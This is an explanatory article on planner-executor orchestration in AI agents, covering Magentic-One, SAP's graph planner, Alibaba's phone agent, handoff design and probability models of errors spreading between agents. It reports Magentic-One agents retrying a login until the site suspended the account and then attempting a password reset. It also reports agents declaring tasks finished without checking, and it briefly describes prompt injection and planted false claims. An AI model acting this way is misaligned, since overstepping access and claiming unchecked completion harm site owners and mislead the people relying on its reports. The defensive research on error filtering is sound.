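# Planner-executor orchestration in deployed AI agents: how it works and how reliable it is

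## What planners and executors are

Planner-executor orchestration divides the work of an AI agent between language models. One model, the planner, turns a person's request into subtasks, and one or more others, the executors, carry them out with tools such as a web browser, a file reader or a code interpreter. Developers use it for jobs with many steps, such as finding a price on an unfamiliar site or gathering sources for a report. Many companies do not disclose whether their agents work this way, so public knowledge of the design comes mostly from research prototypes and the few firms that have described their systems.

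### One agent in a loop

An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness in *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), runs any tool call in that text (a search, a click, a line of code) and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it.

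*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop a form that many later agents copied. The model alternated between thoughts, actions and observations. To answer questions using Wikipedia, it had three actions: searching for a page, looking up a phrase on that page, and finishing with an answer. Between actions it could write a thought, such as a note on which fact was still missing. A thought doesn't affect the outside world, but it is added to the context, the running text of everything the model has seen and done, which the model uses to choose its next action.

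That context keeps growing. After thirty steps, it may contain the goal, the original plan, the contents of a dozen web pages and any early mistake. When Yao and colleagues read 50 failed runs, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Their evidence comes from a 2022 model and concerns single agents, not orchestration, but designers had this kind of problem in mind when they split the loop between a planner and an executor.

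### Splitting the loop

A planner is the agent that turns a request into subtasks and decides what happens next. An executor is the agent that carries out a subtask with tools and reports back. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The planner writes two subtasks: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor uses the first subtask and the current page's code to choose a link and click it. After the page changes, the planner reads the new page along with the earlier plan and actions, then writes a new plan that includes the contributor's name.

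A handoff is a message that passes a subtask or a result from one agent to another. Replanning means changing the remaining plan after seeing the results of execution. An orchestrator is a planner that also assigns subtasks, tracks progress and decides when the job is done.

Suppose the executor had misread the page and passed the wrong name to the planner. The planner would have used that name in its next plan, and the system would have pursued the wrong person. This is error propagation, the passing of a mistake from one step or agent into later ones. A verifier, a program or model that checks a result before the system relies on it, might have caught the mistake at the handoff. Otherwise, an engineer could find it afterwards in the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Someone could also introduce the wrong name deliberately through prompt injection, by planting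 text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

Planners differ in how much they observe directly. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system whose orchestrator directs four specialists. The paper compares the orchestrator's exchanges with the browsing specialist to telephone technical support. The orchestrator cannot operate the web page itself, so it sends an instruction and gets back a screenshot and a written description of what happened.

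The same model can fill both roles. Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-E*, tested a web agent in which GPT-4-Turbo was both planner and executor, with a separate context for each role. The planner started a new browser agent for each subtask, whose history contained none of the earlier steps, and received a summary in return. Two copies of one model presumably share many of its blind spots, so adding a second role does not necessarily add an independent check. A single agent can also plan and carry out its own work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, count a model that plans, acts and then criticizes its own work as one agent, because one model instance does all of it in a single sequence. ComputerTerminal, though labeled as Magentic-One's fourth specialist, is a tool under the definition above because it only runs code and contains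 no language model.

A planner's plan also differs from a procedure that engineers fixed in advance, because the planner writes its steps at run time for each request. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* calls systems that follow predefined code paths "workflows" and systems in which the model directs its own process "agents". A program that always drafts an outline, checks it and then writes the document is a workflow. The guide also classes the orchestrator-with-workers pattern as a workflow, which is odd because a central model chooses the subtasks for each input. The classification makes some sense, though, because the code fixes the overall structure of a central model, workers and a final synthesis. Most planner-executor systems similarly combine a free-form plan with a fixed structure.

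### Five arrangements

A planner directing one or more executors is one way to combine agents. Kim and colleagues compared five arrangements that differ in which agents exchange messages. In the table, k is the number of steps each agent takes, n the number of agents excluding any orchestrator, r the number of orchestrator rounds, d the number of debate rounds and p the number of rounds of messages between peers. The last column shows roughly how the number of model calls grows.

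| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the final result comes about | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | One agent works through the task alone | k |
| Independent agents | Each agent reports to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | nk + 1 |
| Centralized team | An orchestrator and its workers | The orchestrator divides the task, reviews the results and combines them | rnk + r |
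| Decentralized team | Every agent with every other | The agents debate until they reach a consensus | dnk + 1 |
| Hybrid team | An orchestrator and its workers, plus some workers with each other | The orchestrator combines results that workers have partly discussed | rnk + r + p |

Kim and colleagues list four things to decide when designing an orchestrator: how it combines the workers' outputs, whether it can overrule a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and what ends the job.

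Planner-executor systems are usually centralized, meaning the planner sends out instructions and receives the results. They only loosely match the centralized team in the table, where several workers run at once and the orchestrator can compare their answers. Agent-E's planner gives one subtask at a time to one browser agent, so it has only one report to assess. Findings about handoffs in centralized teams therefore apply to a system like Agent-E, but findings about parallel work or comparing answers apply much less.

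Showing that a team of agents does better requires a single-agent baseline, which is one agent given the same task, tools and computing budget. The budget is the easiest of these to get wrong. If a team does better while using five times the computation, the extra computation may fully explain the difference.

### Where the idea came from

The separation of planning from execution is much older than language models. Fikes and Nilsson published STRIPS, an early planning program, in 1971, and work on language-model planning such as *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) still cites it. A classical planner takes a formal description of the starting state, the goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In the simplest version, every action has exactly one outcome, so the planner can compute the end state without observing the world.

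Daneshi, Patra and colleagues report in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* that engineers working on robots and spacecraft most often settled on a cycle of executing, observing, monitoring and replanning. The monitoring step checks whether the world still matches the plan's assumptions. A related tradition, hierarchical task networks, breaks large tasks into smaller ones until only basic actions remain. Chen and colleagues trace the manager-and-worker structure to feudal reinforcement learning, in which a manager sets sub-goals for workers.

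Daneshi and colleagues also point out that a language-model executor has far more room than a classical one to produce results its planner did not anticipate. In their example, a planner lays out a conference trip and passes "book a flight" to a language-model agent, which queries a booking site and picks a flight. The planner did not list the possible flights beforehand and does not control the choice, but the choice affects later steps, such as when the taxi should arrive.

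Language-model planning began with prompts. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced a popular instruction to think step by step with one to devise a plan and then carry it out. One model did both in a single prompt, without tools. The plan alone brought a modest gain, raising GPT-3's average score on six sets of mathematics problems from 70.4% to 72.9%.

In the same month, *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among three modules. A Planner writes the whole plan before any tool returns a result, Workers run the tools, and a Solver writes the answer. When a step needs an earlier result, the Planner leaves a labelled placeholder that the result later fills. A plan like this is a dependency graph because it records which subtasks must finish before others can start.

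The motive was cost. Auto-GPT, an early program for running tasks autonomously, easily spent more than a dollar on one multi-step request. Companies charge by the token, a word fragment, and an agent of the ReAct type sends its entire history back to the model at every step. Let Q, C and S be the tokens in the question, the standing instructions and the worked examples, and let each step add e tokens. Over k steps the model then reads about

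k(Q + C + S) + e·k(k − 1)/2

tokens, which grows with the square of k. Xu and colleagues' design reads about 2(Q + C) + S + ke. At ten steps the history costs 45e in the first case and 10e in the second. On six public benchmarks it used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct on average and scored 4.4 percentage points higher. These were mostly question-answering tasks of a few steps each, where a plan written blind has little time to go stale.

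Fixed plans are riskier on websites, where a search may return nothing and the executor may carry on anyway. Agent-E and Magentic-One, both from 2024, therefore return to the planner during the job. Plan-and-Act goes further and replans after every executor step. It is not settled whether replanning that often is worth the extra tokens. Chen and colleagues cite a study of data-handling tasks in which making a full plan and revising it only when needed matched step-by-step planning with a third to a half of the tokens.

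Recent agents still use this split. Mostafa and Saha (2026), in *RunAgent SuperBrowser*, describe a browsing agent with an Orchestrator that routes the request, a Planner that evaluates progress every few steps and a Worker that chooses each action. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) addresses a weakness in the handoff, which is that the planner and actor can interpret the same screen differently. If their interpretations conflict, the system has both re-examine the screen before it executes the disputed action.

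### Why designers split the roles

Builders of these systems give several reasons for separating the planner from the executor. All can be tested, and builders themselves have already reported evidence against some.

The most common reason to separate planning from execution is to shorten the context each model handles. Erdogan and colleagues argue that a model which must both hold the strategy and manage every click tends to lose track of its goal. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that looks up an order and takes in more than 2,000 tokens of order history. A separate lookup agent could pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) makes a similar case for the company's programming agent, because old files and abandoned ideas pile up in long sessions, slowing responses and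 raising the cost. These benefits depend on the lookup agent selecting the right information, since the support agent cannot detect that something important was left out.

Another reason to divide work among agents is to simplify the choice of tools. Fourney and colleagues suggest that a model can choose more easily among a few specialists than among dozens of actions. Anthropic reports in a guide that an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one, but it also recommends trying a search tool that loads tool descriptions only when the agent needs them, which addresses the problem without a second agent.

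Developers also hope to save money by giving routine steps to a cheaper model. The research assistant described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* used Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the lighter Claude Sonnet 4 for its subagents. Xu and colleagues did the reverse and trained a small model as the planner. A lower price per token does not guarantee a cheaper job, though. Anthropic found that teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks.

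Anthropic reported that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, compared with its earlier agents, which searched one step at a time. In a later guide, the company compared teams with a single agent instead, and warned that teams often take longer overall. According to that guide, the main benefit of parallel work is wider coverage.

It is not clear that planning and execution should be separated at all. Anthropic advises developers to divide work by the information it needs, not by type of activity, and gives planning and implementing the same software feature as an example of a bad split. In one of its experiments, with a separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. That experiment involved software development, where every stage needs the same background. Clicking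 on a web page may need much less of it, so the split could suit browsing better.

The last reason is that people can read a plan. Anthropic recommends showing an agent's planning steps to its users, and a short list of subtasks is easier to check than hundreds of clicks. Checking the plan is less useful when the system doesn't follow it closely. In Magentic-One, the plan is a hint that neither the orchestrator nor the specialists have to follow exactly. In Plan-and-Act, the planner rewrites the plan after every step, so a user who approved the first version hasn't approved the later ones.

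## How the work is divided in documented systems

Three systems have public papers detailed enough to follow a request from start to finish: Microsoft's Magentic-One, a research system from the business-software company SAP, and Alibaba's phone assistant Qwen-Planner-Agent. Magentic-One's orchestrator writes its plan in prose and refers back to it, SAP's system turns the plan into a graph that software enforces, and Qwen-Planner-Agent mostly keeps the plan in the planner model's running context. The results for Magentic-One and SAP's system concern orchestration, but most of the results for Qwen-Planner-Agent concern one agent calling tools. Only one category of its main test covers work passed to other agents.

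### Magentic-One's two loops

Fourney and colleagues describe Magentic-One's control loop step by step, but they tested the system on models from 2024, so its scores are out of date.

When a request arrives, the orchestrator starts a document called the task ledger. Before planning, it fills in four lists: facts that the user gave or the team has verified, facts to look up, facts to work out by calculation or reasoning, and educated guesses. The list of guesses holds uncertain information from the model's training, so that it isn't treated as established. The orchestrator then reads a description of each team member and writes a plan in ordinary prose that assigns every step to an agent. Fourney and colleagues call this process the outer loop.

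On each pass through the inner loop, the orchestrator fills in another document, the progress ledger, by answering five questions: whether the request is fully satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. The chosen agent then acts and reports back, and the loop repeats.

The orchestrator also keeps a counter, which goes up whenever its answers indicate a loop or a lack of progress. In the experiments, the agents continued as long as the counter was at two or below. When the counter goes higher, the orchestrator leaves the inner loop, writes down what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger and drafts a new plan. All the agents then clear their contexts to remove clutter from the failed attempt. The run ends when the orchestrator judges the task complete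 or reaches a limit on time or attempts. If it reaches a limit, it gives the user its best guess.

In this arrangement, replanning depends on the orchestrator's own judgment of progress. If the agents work steadily on the wrong thing, they don't stall, so the counter doesn't increase and the orchestrator doesn't replan.

Fourney and colleagues divided the specialists by tool rather than by job title, reasoning that a "researcher" and an "analyst" would both need a browser. WebSurfer uses an annotated screenshot to turn each instruction into a single browser action, such as a click or a scroll. It can also answer a question about a whole page at once, so the orchestrator doesn't have to keep telling it to scroll. FileSurfer opens documents in a read-only viewer that converts them to text, so it can't answer questions about a chart or a page layout. Coder writes Python programs, and ComputerTerminal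 runs them.

On GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches, file reading and calculation, Magentic-One answered 32% correctly with GPT-4o in every role and 38% when o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, handled the outer loop and the coding. People scored 92%. Compared with rival systems of the time, Magentic-One did relatively better on hard tasks than on easy ones. Fourney and colleagues suspect that its fixed overhead helps on tasks with many steps but only adds chances for error on tasks with few. A task could take dozens of model calls, several dollars and tens of minutes.

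They also tested the system with parts removed. Replacing the orchestrator with one that only chose which agent spoke next lowered performance on GAIA's validation questions by 31%. This removed the ledgers, the plan, the loop detection and the explicit instructions together, so the result suggests that they help as a group but doesn't show which of them mattered. Removing a single specialist lowered performance by between 21% (Coder or ComputerTerminal) and 39% (FileSurfer). These figures are weak evidence for dividing the work, because removing a specialist also removed its tools, and a system that can't read files will do worse on questions about files however its work is divided. The remaining agents sometimes found workarounds. In one case where no agent could run code, FileSurfer read a program and worked out what it would print.

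For the error analysis, GPT-4o read the logs, wrote a postmortem for each task and grouped the causes under labels. The most common label was for agents repeating an action after it had failed, such as running the same fruitless search, even though the stall counter exists to stop pointless repetition. The second was for declaring a task finished without checking the result, and the third was for navigating websites clumsily. This ranking is only a rough guide, because GPT-4o was analyzing a team built mostly on GPT-4o.

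Persistence can also do harm. During development, a configuration error kept the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password.

### SAP's dependency graph

Magentic-One's plan is written in prose, so a program cannot determine from it whether step four needs the result of step two. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes a design from SAP in which the plan is a dependency graph instead. The prose approach persists, though. The paper notes that Microsoft lists a "Magentic" pattern among its recommended ways of coordinating agents.

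SAP's system is designed for a company that already has many specialist agents, for invoices, payroll, travel and so on, and needs to coordinate them. The planner first lists the information the task requires and chooses agents by comparing that list with short summaries of every registered agent. It is prompted to include an agent when in doubt, because leaving out a needed agent loses information, while including an extra one does little harm. It then loads full descriptions of only the chosen agents, which keeps hundreds of irrelevant pages out of its context.

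Next it writes the graph. Each node names an agent and a task, and can also list the information needed from earlier nodes, any constraints, the expected output and the nodes it depends on. The prompt allows a dependency only when an agent cannot start without a specific value from an earlier one, such as an order number. Before anything runs, the system checks that the graph has no cycles, that every reference points to a real node, and that the dependencies are consistent. Without this check, a malformed plan would fail after some of the work was done.

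SAP's Executor dispatches tasks to specialist agents, which carry them out. It sends out every node in the plan graph whose prerequisites are complete, waits for the replies, and then sends out the next batch. A smaller, cheaper model writes each agent's instruction and evaluates the reply. It can accept the reply, send an amended request, or interrupt the run for a change of plan. The Executor receives only the graph and the results so far, not the conversation behind the plan, so the planner has to include anything the Executor will need in the graph.

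The system considers replanning after an interruption, after a set number of agent calls, and when it resumes a paused task. It first determines whether the plan needs to change and, if so, whether the change requires different agents. If the current agents are sufficient, it edits the graph and keeps the completed nodes. Otherwise, it selects agents again, using the earlier results and error messages.

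Dhanyamraju and colleagues compared this with a ReAct-style coordinator, which has no graph and decides after each reply which specialist to call next. Both systems delegate to the same specialists, so the test compares planning ahead with planning step by step. It does not show whether a team outperforms a single agent. The test used 208 scenarios drawn from SAP's business processes, and a judging model scored each final answer by the share of expected facts it contained.

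| Scenario | What it mainly tests | Under 10 agents: graph / ReAct | 200 agents: graph / ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Finding the one to three agents that matter | 91% / 96% | 36% / 54% |
| Parallel | Running independent subtasks together | 95% / 92% | 52% / 52% |
| Complex | Mixing dependent and independent subtasks | 87% / 74% | 73% / 82% |
| Failure | Noticing an incomplete reply and asking again | 94% / 98% | 32% / 59% |

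In the middle group, with 20 to 80 agents, the graph system led in all four kinds of scenario, but with 200 agents it led in none. Performance on simple tasks dropped sharply with 200 agents, which suggests that finding the right agent was harder than arranging the steps. Dhanyamraju and colleagues think that replanning made this worse for the graph system, because each full replan searched the same crowded list of agents again. Their explanation is plausible, but the two systems also differed in how they planned, executed and recovered, and the three groups contained different scenarios. The margins of error for the failure scenarios with 200 agents were about 30 points either way.

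The graph system seemed to produce better-worded requests. With 200 agents, 73% of its requests to the right specialists named the correct record and asked for everything needed, compared with 57% for ReAct. But it used roughly 164,000 tokens per event, compared with ReAct's 66,000.

All the specialists were simulated. Each made one model call and returned prewritten facts if the request identified the right machine, order or customer. The scoring also did not penalize false statements added to a correct answer. The results are therefore relevant to how the design chooses and sequences agents, but provide little evidence of how it would handle a wrong answer from a specialist.

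### Qwen-Planner-Agent on the phone

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a September report from a team at Alibaba, describes an assistant that operates a phone's apps and settings. A trained planner model reads the request and picks each action. The harness around it supplies the tools available at that moment, written procedures for using them, and relevant memories of the user. A separate executor applies the action and returns a result, a change in the device's state or an error. The executor is mostly a software layer rather than an agent, but in some jobs the planner hands work to other agents by starting a session that operates a particular app.

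One recorded run, in which the task was to cast a phone's picture to another screen, shows why the device's state matters. The conversation contained a misleading acknowledgment of success, but the tool results showed that one cast was still active and that the device had rejected a request to start another. After handling two unrelated requests about the phone's hotspot, the agent returned to the task. It relied on the tool results, stopped the active cast, waited until the device reported that it was idle, and then started the new cast in the bedroom. A planner that relied on the acknowledgment would have based its next steps on a success that had not happened.

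In another run, the user wanted files sorted. The planner started a session in WhatsApp, waited for it to report three completed downloads, and then passed the filenames and destination folders to a session in the file manager. SAP's system would have recorded the second session's dependency on the first in its graph and enforced it, but here the planner model had to keep track of it. All the example runs in the report succeed, so they show what the system can do but don't indicate how reliably it does so.

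The main test, MobilePA-Bench, has more than 1,700 tasks and checks the outcome through tool calls, the final state of the device or the agent's behavior. Several of the system's developers also built the benchmark. The 27-billion-parameter version, the stronger of two, scored 77.05%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 76.84% and Claude Opus 5 at 75.71%. Without the harness, the same planner scored 71.90%, behind four of the other models tested.

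On tasks that involved coordinating other agents, the system scored 59.55%, its lowest result in any category and well below Claude Fable 5's 68.54%. This category was the weakest for twelve of the thirteen outside models too, so its tasks may be harder than the rest. The system still led the overall table despite getting about two in five of these tasks wrong, which makes the overall score a poor guide to its orchestration. Adding the harness to the weaker version didn't change its score on these tasks.

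### What a handoff has to carry

An executor that starts with an empty context has only the information in the handoff. SAP's node format is a reasonable list of what the handoff should include: the subtask's goal, its constraints, the context from earlier steps, and the expected output. If the constraints are missing, the executor may return a good answer to a less restricted question. It may also leave out a number that the next step needs if the handoff doesn't specify the expected output.

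*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on building software agents for businesses. Each build was split between an orchestrator and a coding agent that saw only the orchestrator's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields went missing, which is enough to make a working program unusable by the software that calls it. Most of these cases involved weaker models, and the strongest had none.

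Handoffs can be free text, a typed form with named fields, or a mixture. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual trade-off: free text is flexible and easy to write but hard for a program to parse, while typed messages require both sides to agree on a format in advance. Ordinary code can check a typed message. If a result must contain a price, a currency and a date, a few lines of code can reject a reply that omits one of them or gives the price as a word. Checking the same facts in a paragraph takes another model, which can misread it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a fixed format gives engineers an obvious place to attach logging and tests.

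Common standards leave most of this to the designer. SAP's system sends its messages through A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), A2A defines a bare framework of roles, parts and metadata but does not rigorously define their contents.

A correctly filled form can still carry a wrong or weakened instruction. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how firm restrictions, such as an order to stop until someone approves, get weakened. A summary may drop the restriction or reduce it to a caveat. If the handoff puts a deadline before the restriction, the next agent may treat the stop as a change to work already under way. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested five ways of writing handoffs, from open summaries to a typed form with separate fields for facts and for the limits on their use. The typed form did not reliably beat free text.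 The skill of the model filling in the form may matter more. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) passed briefs through chains of agents in five formats and concluded that how much the format matters depends on the model's capability.

A typed handoff can be made more useful by writing each requirement as a condition that code can test against the final decision. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator copied each requirement word for word from the user's request and paired it with such a condition. The code could then compare the final settings with the user's own requirements instead of the last agent's paraphrase. The remaining violations came from the copying step, since they disappeared when the researchers replaced the model's extracted list with a correct one. Code can check every later agent's work against the list, but it can't detect a requirement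 that the list omits.

### Faults in the plan itself

A perfect handoff doesn't help if the plan schedules it at the wrong time. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) names five ways a planner can get a dependency graph wrong. Its running example is a programming job in which the agent searches for two files, reads both, analyzes the bug, tries either of two fixes and runs the tests.

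| Fault | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing dependency | The analysis starts before one file has arrived | A check on the step's output can catch it, and recovery begins |
| Needless dependency | One search waits for the other | The system notices nothing and loses time |
| Wrong joining rule | The tests wait for both fixes when either would do | The system keeps trying to rescue the fix that doesn't work |
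| Subtasks too fine | Finding, opening and reading a file become three steps | The system notices nothing and pays for extra coordination |
| Subtasks too coarse | Both searches become one step | They can't run in parallel, and a failure is hard to trace |

A joining rule determines whether a step waits for all of the results before it or starts after any one of them. Starting too early looks more dangerous than waiting unnecessarily, because a step that needs two results but has only one may guess the other and continue without raising an error.

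Structural checks like SAP's catch none of these errors as long as the graph is well formed, and a graph with a missing link is still valid. Wei relies on checking each step's output, and distinguishes checks of form (whether the fields are present and of the right type) from checks of meaning (whether the analysis is right). Code checks form almost without error, but checking meaning often falls to a language model, which may approve a fluent analysis that covers only half the evidence.

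Wei also proposes stricter rules for recovery than SAP uses. The system must first retry a failed step, then adjust that step's settings, and only then ask for a new plan. It may not change a plan's structure while the plan is running, so the trace always shows which version of the plan governed each action. These rules guard against endless replanning but waste effort when the plan was wrong from the start. If the plan uses the wrong joining rule, for instance, the system must go through retries and adjustments that cannot help before it may correct the rule.

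The proposal has no experimental support, and explicit graphs are still rare. In Wei's survey of 70 open-source agent projects, 42 used a plain loop and about one in twenty used a graph.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose an employee asks for a refundable hotel room in Lisbon for two nights, at no more than $400 including taxes, and wants the expense request filed as well. The case is invented, though SAP's catalog of simulated agents does include one that books travel and several that deal with expenses. A planner of SAP's kind might write this graph:

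| Subtask | Waits for | Constraints | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a room | Nothing | Two nights, refundable, at most $400 with taxes | Hotel, total price, cancellation deadline |
| Look up the expense rules | Nothing | Hotel stays abroad | Expense category, required documents |
| Book the room | Find a room | Same hotel and dates, refundable | Confirmation number, amount charged |
| File the expense request | Book the room; look up the expense rules | Follow the expense rules | Request number |

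The search and the rules lookup don't depend on any other task, so they start at the same time. The search executor opens a travel site and finds a room at $180 a night with free cancellation. The site adds 15% in taxes and fees only at checkout. The executor doubles the nightly rate and returns a total price of $360.

The planner compares $360 with $400 and accepts the room. The $360 is a price without tax that an executor read off a search page, and the stay actually costs $414. The record doesn't mark the price as pre-tax, so the planner and every later step will treat $360 as the cost of the stay.

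Typed fields don't prevent this. The reply contains a number in the right currency and under the limit, so it passes any format check. The error would probably count as a data gap in *AgentAsk* (2025), which sorts handoff errors into four kinds. A data gap means that the message lacks something the receiver needs, and these made up 29.1% of the errors in the paper's 824 annotated cases. A better form would have separate fields for the room rate, the taxes and the total, so that code could reject a reply that left the tax blank, though it would still accept a zero.

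The next chance to catch the mistake comes at checkout, where the booking executor sees $414 on the page. In the table, the planner left the price limit out of the booking subtask because the search had supposedly taken care of it. If the limit had been there, the executor could have refused to pay and reported the conflict. The dispatcher would have interrupted the run, and the replanner could have kept the finished lookup of the expense rules and sent out a new search for a room that costs under $400 at checkout. The replanner would also have had to reopen the original search, because a replanner that keeps finished work also keeps any mistakes in it that it doesn't recognize.

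Without the limit, the executor pays and returns a confirmation number and an amount charged of $414. The planner now has two prices for the same room. If it compares the charge with the employee's limit, it can cancel the refundable room free of charge before the deadline. If it doesn't, the expense agent may receive the planner's $360 along with a receipt for $414. Comparing the two would reveal the error, but an expense agent that used only the planner's figure would request $54 too little.

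Magentic-One's loop would probably not catch the error before payment. After the search, the orchestrator would find that the team was making progress and not repeating itself, so the stall counter would stay at zero, and $360 could be listed among the verified facts in the task ledger. Plan-and-Act's planner replans after every step, so it would receive the checkout page before anyone paid. It would still have to detect that the total had changed and take the employee's limit into account.

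## What theory says about errors that spread

In the hotel example, one wrong price passed through every later step. Simple probability models estimate how often such a mistake should ruin a task and how much checking should help. The formulas for a chain of steps apply to any agent, with or without a planner. The models of messages between agents apply only to teams.

### A chain of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what came before, and any failed step ruins the task. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^n. An executor that gets each step right 95% of the time would therefore complete about 60% of ten-step tasks.

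By the same formula, small gains in per-step accuracy p let an agent complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves it for the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p). An agent that has to succeed half the time can manage about 14 steps at p = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999.

A planner adds another way to fail. If the plan is right with probability q, the task succeeds with probability q·p^n. With q = 0.8 and the same ten steps, that is 48%. Better execution cannot raise the success rate above 80%, because even perfect executors (p = 1) fail when the plan is wrong.

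Below that ceiling, execution usually matters more on long tasks. Raising q by 1% raises the success rate by 1%, but raising p by 1% raises it by about 10% over ten steps. The formula also treats the plan as fixed. For a planner that replans, q must be the chance that the plan becomes right in time, and replanning can also make a correct plan wrong.

### Adding a verifier

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, extends the formula to a verifier that makes mistakes of its own. The catch rate c is the chance that it flags a real error, and the fix rate r is the chance that the system then repairs it. The false-alarm rate f is the chance that it flags a correct step, and the breakage rate b is the chance that the needless "repair" does damage. A correct step survives with probability 1 − fb, and a wrong step becomes right with probability cr. The new success rate per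 step is therefore

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Subtracting p from both sides shows that the verifier helps only if (1 − p)cr > pfb, that is, only if it repairs more steps than it breaks.

Dastidar measured c = 0.20 and r = 0.75, with no false alarms, in a test of a company's own spreadsheet agent. These rates are for whole tasks, so the table applies them to individual steps only as an illustration. The higher catch rate is hypothetical.

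| Verifier | Success per step | Ten steps | Fifty steps | Ten steps, plan right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 48% |
| c = 0.20, r = 0.75, f = 0 | 0.9575 | 65% | 11% | 52% |
| c = 0.80, r = 0.75, f = 0 | 0.98 | 82% | 36% | 65% |

False alarms matter more as the executor improves, because there are more correct steps to damage and fewer errors to repair. A verifier that helps a weak executor can therefore make a strong one worse. In the middle row, the verifier repairs 0.75% of all steps. If half of its false alarms led to damage, a false-alarm rate of 1.6% would cancel that benefit. For an executor with p = 0.99, a rate of 0.3% would cancel it.

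The formula also predicts that checking has a larger relative benefit on longer chains. Dastidar initially thought the company's results on GAIA showed this, but the pattern disappeared after a correction to the scores, so the prediction is still untested. Checking steps does not raise q, because that requires comparing the plan with the user's request.

### Errors that pass between agents

The chain formula doesn't account for a false claim that enters several agents' contexts and then returns to the agent that started it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model this much as epidemiologists model an infection. An agent counts as infected if it asserts the claim or produces output that depends on the claim, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

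The model has three ingredients. The matrix A records who reads whom: its entry a_ij is 1 if agent j's output goes into agent i's context, and 0 otherwise. The number β is the chance, in each round, that an infected agent passes the claim to an agent that reads it. The number δ is the chance that an infected agent drops the claim, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i is infected at round t, then

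s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))[1 − ∏_j(1 − βa_ij s_j(t))]

The first term covers agents that stay infected. In the second term, the product is the chance that every attempt to pass on the claim fails, so the bracket is the chance that at least one succeeds.

While few agents hold the claim, each round multiplies the infection by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A). The spectral radius ρ(A) is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and it measures how strongly the connections feed an error back into the team. The infection grows when this factor exceeds 1, or equivalently when βρ(A) > δ. A team where an orchestrator exchanges messages with four workers has ρ(A) = 2, while a team of five agents that all read one another has ρ(A) = 4. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, an error would die out in the first team and spread in the second.

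In a planner-executor system, messages flow only forwards along the dependency graph between replans. ρ(A) is then zero, so the condition never holds, even though an error at the start can still reach every later step.

Xie and colleagues planted false claims in teams of agents and fitted β and δ to the growing share of agents that relied on them. The best fit was β = 0.67 and δ = 0 for centralized teams, and β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for decentralized teams. The fitted curves typically missed the observed shares by 3 to 7 percentage points. That is close, but the researchers chose β and δ separately for each arrangement to match curves they already had. Since δ was almost zero in every arrangement, the runs show only errors that spread and don't test whether errors die out below the threshold. Xie and colleagues call their risk measure a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

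In LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks with a central orchestrator, a false claim planted in the orchestrator infected every agent. Planted in a worker, it infected 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because it had to get past the orchestrator first. This suggests that a planner's mistakes are more dangerous than an executor's, though a planted claim may be more persuasive than an ordinary mistake.

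The proposed mitigation is a filter that splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It sends claims that contradict the record back to the sender for correction. Depending on the setting, it labels uncertain claims as unverified or checks them against outside evidence. In the model's terms, this lowers β and raises δ.

Across three frameworks, the filter kept the planted claim out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens per usable result, against 13,000 for self-review, and took more than twice as long. When Xie and colleagues let the filter detect errors but not block messages, the success rate fell to 3%. The filter also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built for checking claims, which a deployed system may lack.

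### A hub that detects workers' errors

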